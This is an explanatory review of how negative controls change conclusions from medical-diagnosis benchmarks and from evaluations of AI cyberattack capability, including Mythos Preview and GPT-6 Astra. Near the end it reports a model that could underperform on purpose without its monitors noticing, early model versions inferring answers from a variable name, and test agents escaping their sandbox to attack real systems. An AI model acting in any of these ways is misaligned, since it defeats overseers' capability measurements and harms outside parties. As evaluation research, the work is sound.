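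Chen and colleagues count how often a model repeats its original diagnosis after a case is altered. Their benchmark, MedEinst, has 5,383 pairs of original and altered cases covering 49 diseases. One original describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He and a family member have both had a collapsed lung before, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The altered case changes only his own history, from a collapsed lung to a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg and can travel to the lungs. The right diagnosis is then pulmonary embolism. The family history remains as a distraction, and a baseline model repeated its first diagnosis.

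The last three columns below divide up the pairs whose original the model got right. Some of the shares follow from the published rates.

| System | Originals right | Twin right | Same diagnosis repeated | Another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
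| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| ECR-Agent | 69.5% | 35% | 34% | 31% |

The "same diagnosis repeated" column shows Chen and colleagues' trap rate. By MamaBench's looser count, GPT-5's trap rate would be 71% instead of 52%. A low rate isn't necessarily good. Lingshu-7B repeated its diagnosis less often than GPT-5 mainly because it made more errors of other kinds.

In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the changed finding. Chen and colleagues suspect that stronger models learn typical disease patterns so well that they overlook evidence that contradicts those patterns. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are consistent with this, since they combine the highest accuracy on the original cases with high trap rates. In MamaBench, however, the most accurate models have the lowest trap rates.

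ECR-Agent, the researchers' own system, runs on the open model Qwen3-32B. It lists the patient's findings, looks for evidence that separates the candidate diagnoses, and penalises a diagnosis when an expected finding is missing. Qwen3-32B alone got both cases right in 11.9% of pairs, and ECR-Agent in 24.2%. However, ECR-Agent's store of examples was built from 853 cases made by the same process as the test, so it may have learned how these cases are written.

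### Are the edited patients believable?

A model might fail a twin because the edit has produced a patient no doctor would meet. MedEinst starts from DDXPlus, a dataset of computer-generated patients, and some of its wording is odd. The young man with chest pain, for example, reports having hypoxia, a word few patients would use. But this wording appears in both versions, so it can't by itself explain why models do worse on the twin.

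Four physicians also reviewed 1,500 of the pairs. They checked that each patient was plausible, that both diagnoses fitted and that the edit was minimal. 96.1% of the pairs passed every check. The 3.9% that failed are far too few to account for trap rates of 40% to 60%.

More seriously, some cases may not have one right answer. A previous clot makes a pulmonary embolism more likely in the young man, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and a real doctor would order a scan before deciding. Chen and colleagues also chose originals for which DDXPlus puts the probabilities of the true diagnosis and its closest rival less than half a percentage point apart. This may be why even GPT-5 got only 54.3% of the originals right. The physicians rated the pairs but did not diagnose the patients, so the scores have no human baseline.

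The selection process provides some evidence that the twins are answerable. Three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each twin pointed to its new diagnosis, and a twin was kept only if at least two approved it. So on average, the three models approved at least two-thirds of the twins in the benchmark. Yet when the same models had to diagnose the patients, they got only 11% to 16% of the pairs entirely right. They could apparently recognise a fitting diagnosis when given one, much as some models find errors in a proof only when asked to look for them.

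MamaBench avoids some of these problems because clinicians wrote every case. If a model gives the same diagnosis for the original and edited versions of a case, it has more clearly made a mistake, provided the edit is enough to change the correct diagnosis.

### Questions with the right option removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options but not the patient descriptions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option ("Reassurance" in their example) with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the results, and the test used the 68 questions for which "None of the other answers" was now correct.

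All six models scored lower than on the original versions, by 9 to 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The first two, which lost the least, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The models couldn't repeat their original answers because those options had been removed. They still tended to choose one of the specific options, which is a mistake when all of them are wrong. But the study lacks a control of its own. "None of the other answers" was correct every time, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%.

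In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) fixed this by mixing equal numbers of altered and unaltered questions. They removed the right option and told the models they could decline to answer. The table shows the share of altered MedQA questions that each model answered anyway, with an ordinary prompt and with one that stressed declining when unsure.

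| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

Results were similar on AfriMed-QA, a second set of questions. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also got fewer of the unaltered questions right, so part of its improvement came from being more reluctant to answer. For the other four models, accuracy on unaltered questions fell by only about one point on average, so the safety prompt made them better at telling altered questions from unaltered ones.

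Some of the answers may have been defensible, since a second-best option isn't necessarily wrong. In Bedi and colleagues' study, only 68 of 100 altered questions passed the clinician's check. A model told to pick the best answer might reasonably choose the second best sometimes, but hardly in 81% of cases.

### Answers without the image

A question about an X-ray cannot be answered without the X-ray unless the wording reveals the answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. Two of the systems were language models that never received an image.

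In one set of 452 questions, the finding was always present. The table compares accuracy on that set (partly calculated from the published counts) with balanced accuracy on questions that can't be answered without the image. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| System | Finding always present | Balanced accuracy, image needed |
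|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 92% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | about 87% | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 83% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 6% | 48.9% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image, so it would have ranked first on a test made up only of positive cases. A model that saw no images would have come second.

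Lotfinia and colleagues tested which systems used the image by keeping the question and swapping in another patient's X-ray. The answer should usually stay the same if the new patient has the same label, and change if the label is the opposite. The three multimodal models that passed this test kept 74% to 78% of their correct answers after a same-label swap, but they also kept about half after an opposite-label swap, when those answers were wrong. The net score on the swapped images was 23 to 31 points for these three models and about 1 point for Mistral.

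With no image, Gemma refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL answered, and was still right on 64% of the questions it had answered correctly before. When the researchers showed the models a photograph of a cat, those that used images said "no" whenever they answered. A "no" to pneumonia is correct for a cat photograph, but a doctor could take it to mean that the patient's X-ray was clear, so Gemma's refusals are safer.

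Keeping the same answer is easier to justify when only part of the image is missing. When the researchers blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked, the three models changed between 18% and 34% of their correct answers. In 176 of the 452 cases, the same finding had also been marked elsewhere on the X-ray and was still visible, so a model could have had good reason not to change its answer.

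*MIRAGE* (2026) found that leading commercial models' accuracy without images was greater than the additional accuracy that images brought, in every combination of model and benchmark. A model that scored 40% without images and 75% with them would fit this pattern, though it would clearly be using them. The study's stronger evidence comes from a small text-only model, trained on questions and answers with the images removed. It beat both the leading models and radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark, so the questions must have given away many of the answers.

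*MedQA-MM* (2026) traces some of these giveaways. Across 13 open-model configurations, accuracy was 62.6% with all the information, 54.0% with only the text and 29.7% with only the answer options. The researchers then compiled 1,000 questions with fewer such clues, and text-only accuracy fell to 5.2%. Guessing among four or five options would score much higher, so the set probably favours questions that text-only models get wrong.

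Some newer models do benefit from images in realistic conversations. In *IMCBench* (2026), removing the image lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.2's score fell by 0.17 points, which could be due to chance. The models still had a lay description of what the image showed, so these figures measure only what the image added to that description.

### Deleted findings

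A diagnosis usually rests on several findings, so a model may be right to keep its answer when one of them is removed. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, therefore hid different combinations of findings from five small open models and measured how strongly each model still preferred a diagnosis over its closest rival.

If *v* is the strength of preference, the joint effect of findings A and B is

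*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(neither)

Suppose the preference for pneumonia is 0 with neither fever nor cough, 1 with either alone and 5 with both. The joint effect is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, so the two symptoms together raise the preference by 3 more than the sum of their separate effects.

Five medically trained reviewers examined 130 strong effects and, after discussion, judged 111 clinically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects came from a group that the researchers had marked as suspicious because the absence of a symptom or risk factor raised support for a diagnosis. In one, the absence of recent travel made a model favour an asthma attack. The researchers deliberately selected suspicious effects, so 11 in 130 isn't an estimate of how often models reason badly.

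The same finding can matter for one disease but not for another. Removing skin symptoms weakened the case for lupus, as it should, because lupus often affects the skin. Skin symptoms should make no difference for an inguinal hernia, and removing them didn't change the model's top diagnosis, though they had some odd local effects. A family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, had too much influence. Without it, one model still chose myasthenia gravis but with far less confidence, and another switched to a different diagnosis.

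Hiding "no chest pain" leaves it unknown whether the patient has chest pain, so a test designer can't treat the shortened case as a matched case with the opposite finding. How the finding is hidden also affects the results. When the researchers wrote "not specified" instead of deleting the finding, one model's suspicious effects fell from 1.38 per case to 0.15.

### Treatments with the wrong name

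In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each with reports of the clinical trials that answer it. To make the evidence absurd without removing it, they replaced one treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as heroin.

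Without the trial reports, the nine models were more often uncertain about the altered treatments than about the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers whatever the treatment was called. Even a prompt that encouraged scepticism raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. In up to 80% of answers about dangerous substances, the reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong.

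Whether this is a fault depends on the replacement:

- With a made-up name, following the evidence is reasonable. New drugs have unfamiliar names, and the trial reports are all the model has to go on.
- With an unrelated medical treatment, a careful reader would want to know how it could work, but doctors do find new uses for old drugs.
- With a bowling ball or a toxic dose of cocaine, the model should at least say that the reports can't be right.

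Even in the last case, the answer may be correct, because the task is to report what the given studies show, and "higher" can be an accurate summary of a nonsensical trial. The fault is that the model gives no warning. A treatment's dangerous-sounding name doesn't prove that a report is false, since arsenic trioxide is a standard treatment for one type of leukaemia. Mo and colleagues don't prescribe how models should respond in every case, but they argue that current models follow what they read too readily.

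### Waiting for enough evidence

In practice, evidence is often missing because it hasn't arrived yet. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEVM, a test built from 1,050 published case reports. The model receives a patient's findings one at a time, about 26 in all, and after each it can wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Its first choice is final. Three other models had marked the point at which the findings rule out all but one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

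Models often answered before they had enough evidence. Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1% of cases. Longer reasoning made all seven models that the researchers tried it on answer early more often, in 94% to 99.7% of cases. Larger and newer models answered early less often, but some kept waiting after they had all the evidence they needed.

MedEVM also reorders the early findings, which should not change the answer. Feng and colleagues found that the outcome still changed in 29% to 53% of cases.

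The researchers then added checking steps. Their system looks up findings that distinguish similar diseases, and the model proposes a diagnosis. A second call to the same model reviews the proposal and must quote the patient's record in support. A program checks whether the quotations are genuine. If the proposal fails the review, the system waits for the next finding.

The last column is worked out from the published figures.

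| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Never answered, before → after | Right when it answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 59.8% → 8.4% | 85% → 93% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 5.3% → 2.9% | 64% → 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 2.7% → 2.4% | 63% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 39.3% → 1.3% | 71% → 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 16.4% → 6.0% | 61% → 67% |

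Opus 4.8's gain of 51 points came mostly from answering more often. Previously, 85% of the diagnoses it gave were correct, but it gave none in three-fifths of the cases. DeepSeek also gave more diagnoses, but they were no more reliable than before. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B improved as the design intended, with a larger share of their diagnoses correct.

The system also made the models' diagnoses much less sensitive to the order of findings and to misleading evidence. Reordering the findings changed 44.5% of Opus 4.8's diagnoses without the system and 2.9% with it. In another test, the researchers added strong misleading evidence for a wrong diagnosis. Opus 4.8 chose that diagnosis 27.4% of the time without the system and 6.9% with it. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate fell from 54.4% to 11.0%.

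The checking may not be the main reason for the gain. On a sample of 200 cases, removing the review lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points, and removing the reference material lowered it by 9 to 14.5. Opus 4.8 still scored 75% without either, so most of its gain probably came from other parts of the set-up. One of these limits how much the model sees of its own earlier decisions to wait, so that it doesn't keep waiting just because it waited before. Like the test cases, the reference material came from published case reports, although Feng and colleagues removed any overlap. It might therefore help less with common complaints.

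### Patients with nothing seriously wrong

Every patient in MedEVM, MamaBench and MedEinst has a confirmed diagnosis. The same is true of Microsoft's study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which tested the AI system MAI-DxO on difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers state that none of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure false-positive rates. They also don't know whether the system's advantage on hard cases would carry over to everyday ones. A doctor whose patients mostly have colds and sore backs would need to know how often the system suggests a serious illness without good reason.

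Lotfinia and colleagues' X-ray study does include negatives. Of the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, the right answer was "yes" for 1,102 and "no" for 750. Its most accurate system on these questions was a simple classifier that uses only the image and no language model. The researchers give its accuracy as 72.2% and its balanced accuracy as 68.5%. If *s* is its sensitivity and *c* its specificity, then

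(1,102*s* + 750*c*) / 1,852 = 0.722 and (*s* + *c*) / 2 = 0.685

The solution is a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 49%. The same calculation for Qwen3-VL-32B gives about 61% and 63%.

Suppose a clinic used each of them to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 had the finding (an invented base rate of 1%):

| | Image-only classifier | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the finding, flagged | 88 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
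| People without it, flagged | about 5,000 of 9,900 | about 3,600 of 9,900 |
| Precision in the clinic | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Precision on the study's questions | 72% | 71% |

A positive result from either system would raise the chance that a person has the finding from 1% to only 1.7%, by the precision formula given earlier. On the study's questions, where the correct answer was "yes" 60% of the time, more than 70% of the positive results were right.

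The false-alarm rate might be lower in a screening clinic than in the study. Most of the study's negatives were X-rays that lacked one particular finding but may have shown others, and only 100 were normal. A clinic could also set a stricter cut-off for the classifier, but it would then miss more cases.

But a clinic would probably look for more than one finding. The study covers 13, and each gives a healthy person another chance of a false alarm. Even with 95% specificity for every finding, about half of healthy people would get at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49).

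Handler and colleagues provide a rough indication of how often models are needlessly cautious in ordinary care. They also gave their five models 861 open-ended health questions, some of which contained enough information for a direct answer. On those, the models needlessly asked for more details or sent the person to a doctor 3.5% of the time on average. The safety prompt did not change this average, although it made the models less likely to answer too soon elsewhere.

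Answering too soon was a much more common failure. When a question seemed low-risk but left out details that physicians would have wanted, the models gave specific guidance anyway in 73% to 96% of cases. One person described recurrent hand tremors with no clear cause, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible diagnoses. The 3.5% figure counts only requests for more information and referrals, so it would leave out a needlessly frightening list of that kind given in reply to a question the model could answer.

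## How controls change conclusions about dangerous capability

A missing negative control can make a medical system look more useful than it is. In computer security, it can also distort judgements about how dangerous a model is and who should have access to it. This happened in April 2026 in a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Small models had seemed to match it, and a reader then gave one of them repaired code.

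### Anthropic's case for restricted access

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented the evidence. The model had found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg. It had also found the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747 and written a working exploit for it, an attack that uses the flaw to take over a machine.

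Nobody told the model where these flaws were. Each copy started from a different file, could run the program to test suspected bugs, and either reported a bug or stated that it had found none. Another copy then judged whether the reported bug was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

Carlini and colleagues relied on running the programs to filter out false alarms. Most of the flaws they describe are memory errors, which sanitizers can confirm, and they had found no false positives in FFmpeg.

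Anthropic also compared how well models build exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that this skill had concerned them most and was one of the main reasons for the limited release. Anthropic's case therefore rested on both unaided discovery and exploit building, but AISLE's reply was mainly about discovery.

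### Eight small models and one function

AISLE sells a rival system, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Its founder, Fort, took the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, added a note on what the function does and where its input comes from, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

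The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b explained it completely and Kimi K2 came close, but the other six models missed important parts of it or called the code secure.

Fort concluded that many models could already do much of the discovery work and that the advantage lay in the system around the model. He did not claim that Mythos Preview was weak. He acknowledged that his models had received the right piece of code, sometimes with a hint, so their results were an upper limit on what they would find in a whole program.

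### The repaired function

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and ran both versions three times on each of several models. Six of them completed every run:

| Model | Flawed version flagged | Repaired version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
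| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Most of the false alarms rested on the claim that a negative length could get past the new check, but the variable that holds the length can't be negative. These alarms were therefore wrong, whereas some of the alarms on PrimeVul's patched functions may have pointed to other real flaws.

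The verdicts of the last three models in the table were no better than those of a detector that always answers "vulnerable". Their explanations did show some skill, though. In the original test, every model identified the unsafe operation and estimated how much space the program had left for the data. They could recognise a dangerous step in the code but not the check that made it safe. Fort also suspected that his prompt had encouraged the models to report something.

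### Whole files and a checking stage

AISLE's next test used the scanner it had run on the FreeBSD kernel. According to Fort, six models searched the whole 1,653-line file and then reviewed each finding in five rounds before a final decision. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and falsely reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file.

These totals can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because AISLE replaced half of the models. Only three took both tests:

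| Model | Function: flaw found | Function: false alarms | File: flaw found | File: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Together | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Together, the three models raised three fewer false alarms but missed the flaw three times. Their net score was 56 points in both tests. Searching a whole file is harder than judging one function, so an unchanged score may still mean the scanner helped. But GPT-OSS-20b's net score rose from 0 to 67, while Qwen3 32B's fell from 67 to 0.

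The scoring also seems to have changed between the two tests. In the function test, any claim that the repaired code was still vulnerable counted as a false alarm. In the file test, Fort describes a run on the repaired file as successful if it reported nothing related to CVE-2026-4747. If he applied this rule throughout, a run could have reported other, nonexistent flaws and still passed. This matters because when clearbluejar reran the same scanner with another model, 29 of its 30 findings were false.

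### What the two tests can support

Fort took the false alarms as support for his argument, saying they show why a model needs a system around it to catch its errors. Commenters on a forum thread, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, disagreed. One wrote that 12 false positives in 18 suggested terrible specificity. Others objected that AISLE had isolated the relevant code and hadn't shown that the small models could build a working exploit.

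Three runs on one flaw are not enough to support either reading. If GPT-OSS-120b wrongly flagged the repaired function 60% of the time, it would still have about a 6% chance of passing all three runs. More runs would fix this problem, but the larger problem is that AISLE tested only one repair, so the 12 false alarms in 18 runs are weak evidence of how often these models would flag other repaired functions.

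AISLE also didn't test Mythos Preview on the repaired function. Several small models failed this control, but we don't know whether Mythos Preview would have passed it.

The tests support some narrower conclusions. Several cheap models could recognise this flaw when shown the right function, but at least three of them could not recognise the repair. A company using one of those three would need a way to filter the model's reports.

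Another company, Vidoc Security, tried to reproduce Anthropic's examples with larger public models in a coding agent. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. Both models found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan that let a forged certificate pass as genuine, and they did so in every run. This is better evidence that finding these flaws did not require Mythos Preview, although it again covers only a few flaws that were already public.

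### The cost of false alarms to attackers and defenders

Two models that find the same flaws aren't equally capable if one of them also flags most safe code. A failed control therefore weakens any claim that a weak model matches a strong one. The weak model could still be dangerous, because false alarms may be much less of a problem for an attacker than for a defender.

If a share *p* of a model's findings are real, finding one real flaw takes an average of 1/*p* checks. If one finding in 30 is real, as in clearbluejar's rerun, that means 30 checks. They would cost $30 at a hypothetical price of $1 per automatic check, or take 30 hours if an engineer spent an hour on each.

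Attackers and defenders can both automate some of the checking, but an attacker may need only one real flaw from a list of reports and can ignore the rest. A maintainer who receives the same list can't safely skip any report, because it might describe a serious flaw, and also has to fix each real flaw.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows that a searcher may be willing to pay for many failures. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find it. The unsuccessful runs added to the cost just as false alarms would have, though they weren't necessarily false alarms.

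False alarms still hinder attackers. Many kinds of flaw can't be confirmed automatically, and failed attempts against someone else's live system may attract attention. Attackers must also turn a confirmed flaw into a working attack. In response to AISLE's follow-up questions, the small models discussed how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but none built one.

Passing a negative control strengthens the claim that a model is dangerous. It is evidence that the model's reports depend on the flaw itself and not on a tendency to answer yes, and it means that people can use those reports with less checking. AISLE's whole-file result could therefore be read as a warning. If cheap models could find flaws this accurately across many programs, restricting access to one expensive model would offer less protection.

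### Exploits as evidence in OpenAI's threshold decision

Developers set thresholds for dangerous capability that determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI calls its highest threshold "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems and build working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system, given only a general goal.

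On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra had reached it, which made Astra the first model with that designation.

The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, and consists mostly of exploits that were actually run. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores for the first three tests come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which compiles OpenAI's figures.

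| Test | What counts as success | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in V8 | Automatic checks of 16 abilities, up to full control of the program | 100% | 78.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro, 183 flaws in two browser engines | An input triggers the target flaw, and a second agent confirms the cause | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| ExploitGym, 869 known flaws | An exploit retrieves a secret from the target, and an agent confirms which flaw it used | 42.4% | 30.3% |
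| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | An exploit retrieves a secret from the target | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber, 226 tasks on real products | The model achieves a set security objective | 38% | 15% |

Two of these tests use a patched copy of the flawed program as a control. ExploitBench compares the flawed and patched versions to check the simpler abilities, and SEC-bench Pro runs each input on the flawed, patched and latest versions. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader could not reliably detect whether an input had used the target flaw, so it added an agent to investigate the cause.

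In ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro, the program has already failed or leaked its secret by the time an AI judge helps decide which flaw the model used. Unlike the judges in SecPRBench, this judge therefore doesn't have to decide whether a written finding sounds convincing.

The score can depend heavily on which flaw the model uses. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but used the intended flaw in only 157. The benchmark doesn't count the other 69 as successes, but they still matter when judging danger, because the model got its own code to run where it shouldn't have.

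Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence of capability than it looks, because the flaws were public and the model may have remembered some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. In noze's table, Astra scored 39.0% on this set and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, a lead that can't come from remembering those flaws. The gap between Astra's scores on the two sets doesn't measure the effect of memory, because the newer set apparently counts only full control of the program, while the public one gives credit for partial progress and combines five attempts.

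### Missing false-positive rates

The system card's cybersecurity section gives no false-positive rate. This omission matters less than it would in a detection test, because nobody can build a working exploit for a flaw that doesn't exist. OpenAI's definition of Critical also doesn't mention false alarms.

A count of false claims would still be useful, since the definition requires a model to work without human help. If Astra often announced exploits that didn't work, somebody would have to check them. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Without the experts' check, OpenAI would have drawn too strong a conclusion from the first attack.

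The evidence that Astra can attack "many" well-protected systems is weaker than the evidence that its exploits work. OpenAI's experts describe one browser and one operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, the security company that ran the FrontierCyber tests, reports several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But Astra had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven tasks in the hardest category. Irregular had also switched off the browser protection that would normally contain one of the attacks. The two sets of tests used different targets and set-ups, so they don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's decision depends partly on how many systems count as "many".

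Failures are harder to interpret than successes because a model that fails might lack the skill, or it might have needed more time or better tools. OpenAI also found that when researchers pushed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected by its monitors. A low score therefore can't establish that a model is safe the way a working exploit can establish that it is capable.

The card does describe a biology test with difficult negatives. The model had to identify which of five similar proteins would bind to a target, and it wasn't told that only one would. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so the models may have chosen several proteins or none. Negatives can lose their value if the test reveals how many there are, and OpenAI retired this test after finding that some early versions of the model had worked out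 the number from a variable name containing "single_true".

### Government tests of attack skills

The UK's AI Security Institute also mainly reports completed tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in two of ten attempts. No model had completed a similar exercise on an industrial control system.

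These figures don't include a false-positive rate either, but a model that finished all 32 steps must have acted correctly on enough of its findings, however many false ones it pursued. The more important limitation is that the simulated networks Mythos Preview could take over in the institute's tests were "small, weakly defended and vulnerable", as The Decoder quotes the institute. Many real networks have better defences.

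### A survey of results on real software

In November 2026, Lbath, Suri and colleagues reviewed in *SoK* what AI systems had achieved on real software. They rated each system by its precision and by how much of the work it did without human help. They chose precision because nobody knows how many flaws a system misses in real code. An achievement counted only if most of the results held up, so a system could not get credit for a long list of mostly false reports.

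By this standard, AI agents could find and confirm flaws without help by mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues consider the precision of the best systems now comparable to a human expert's. For example, a security firm confirmed 96% of the flaws reported by Aikido Attack, a publicly available agent. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports that the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro produced on one company's code proved true.

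The DeepSeek result supports Fort's general claim better than his own function test did, because it includes an error rate on real code. The result doesn't show that he was right about the small models he tested in April, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is a different model and worked within a larger system.

In a later comparison by Anthropic, the open model GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts on browser-engine flaws, and Mythos Preview, released about four months earlier, did so in 14%. Here the claim that an open model had caught up rests on working exploits, so the objection about false alarms is much weaker. But the comparison covers only one kind of target.

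The survey reports that maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs found by RepoAudit, but 95% of RepoAudit's warnings were false in the comparison of 11 tools described earlier. The two studies used different code and models. The 94% also covers only bugs reported to maintainers, and RepoAudit's developers may have removed weak warnings first.

AI agents also did much of the survey's work, and their first ratings were not very reliable. Two of the researchers rated 16 categories themselves and agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only ten. After the researchers made the rules more explicit and had the agents rate everything again, the agents' ratings matched theirs in 15. The researchers also reviewed every result in the final version.

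### Effects on defenders and attackers in 2026

From January to October 2026, there were 89,749 new CVE records, which are public records of known security flaws, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical in severity also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so Lbath and colleagues can't say how much of the increase is due to AI.

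About 5% of the reports to curl in 2025 were valid, compared with 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL. Valid reports can overwhelm maintainers too. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported by programmes that sent large numbers of reports, compared with 58% to 94% for programmes that sent a smaller selection. Some of the large programmes predate AI tools, and the programmes also differ in the severity and age of their reports. Even so, eliminating false positives wouldn't remove the burden on defenders.

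Attacks have shown no comparable change so far. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws added to the list within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay from record to listing has been between two and five days every year since 2022. The share listed on or before the day of the record has stayed between 24% and 30%.

Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up with the additional flaws, or that attackers may not yet use these systems widely or in ways the lists capture. The lists aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They are also weak evidence that the models pose little danger, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

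### Real intrusions during tests

The clearest evidence that these skills work outside a test came from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment and then attacked several real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lbath and colleagues report that Hugging Face and the research organisation METR independently confirmed this.

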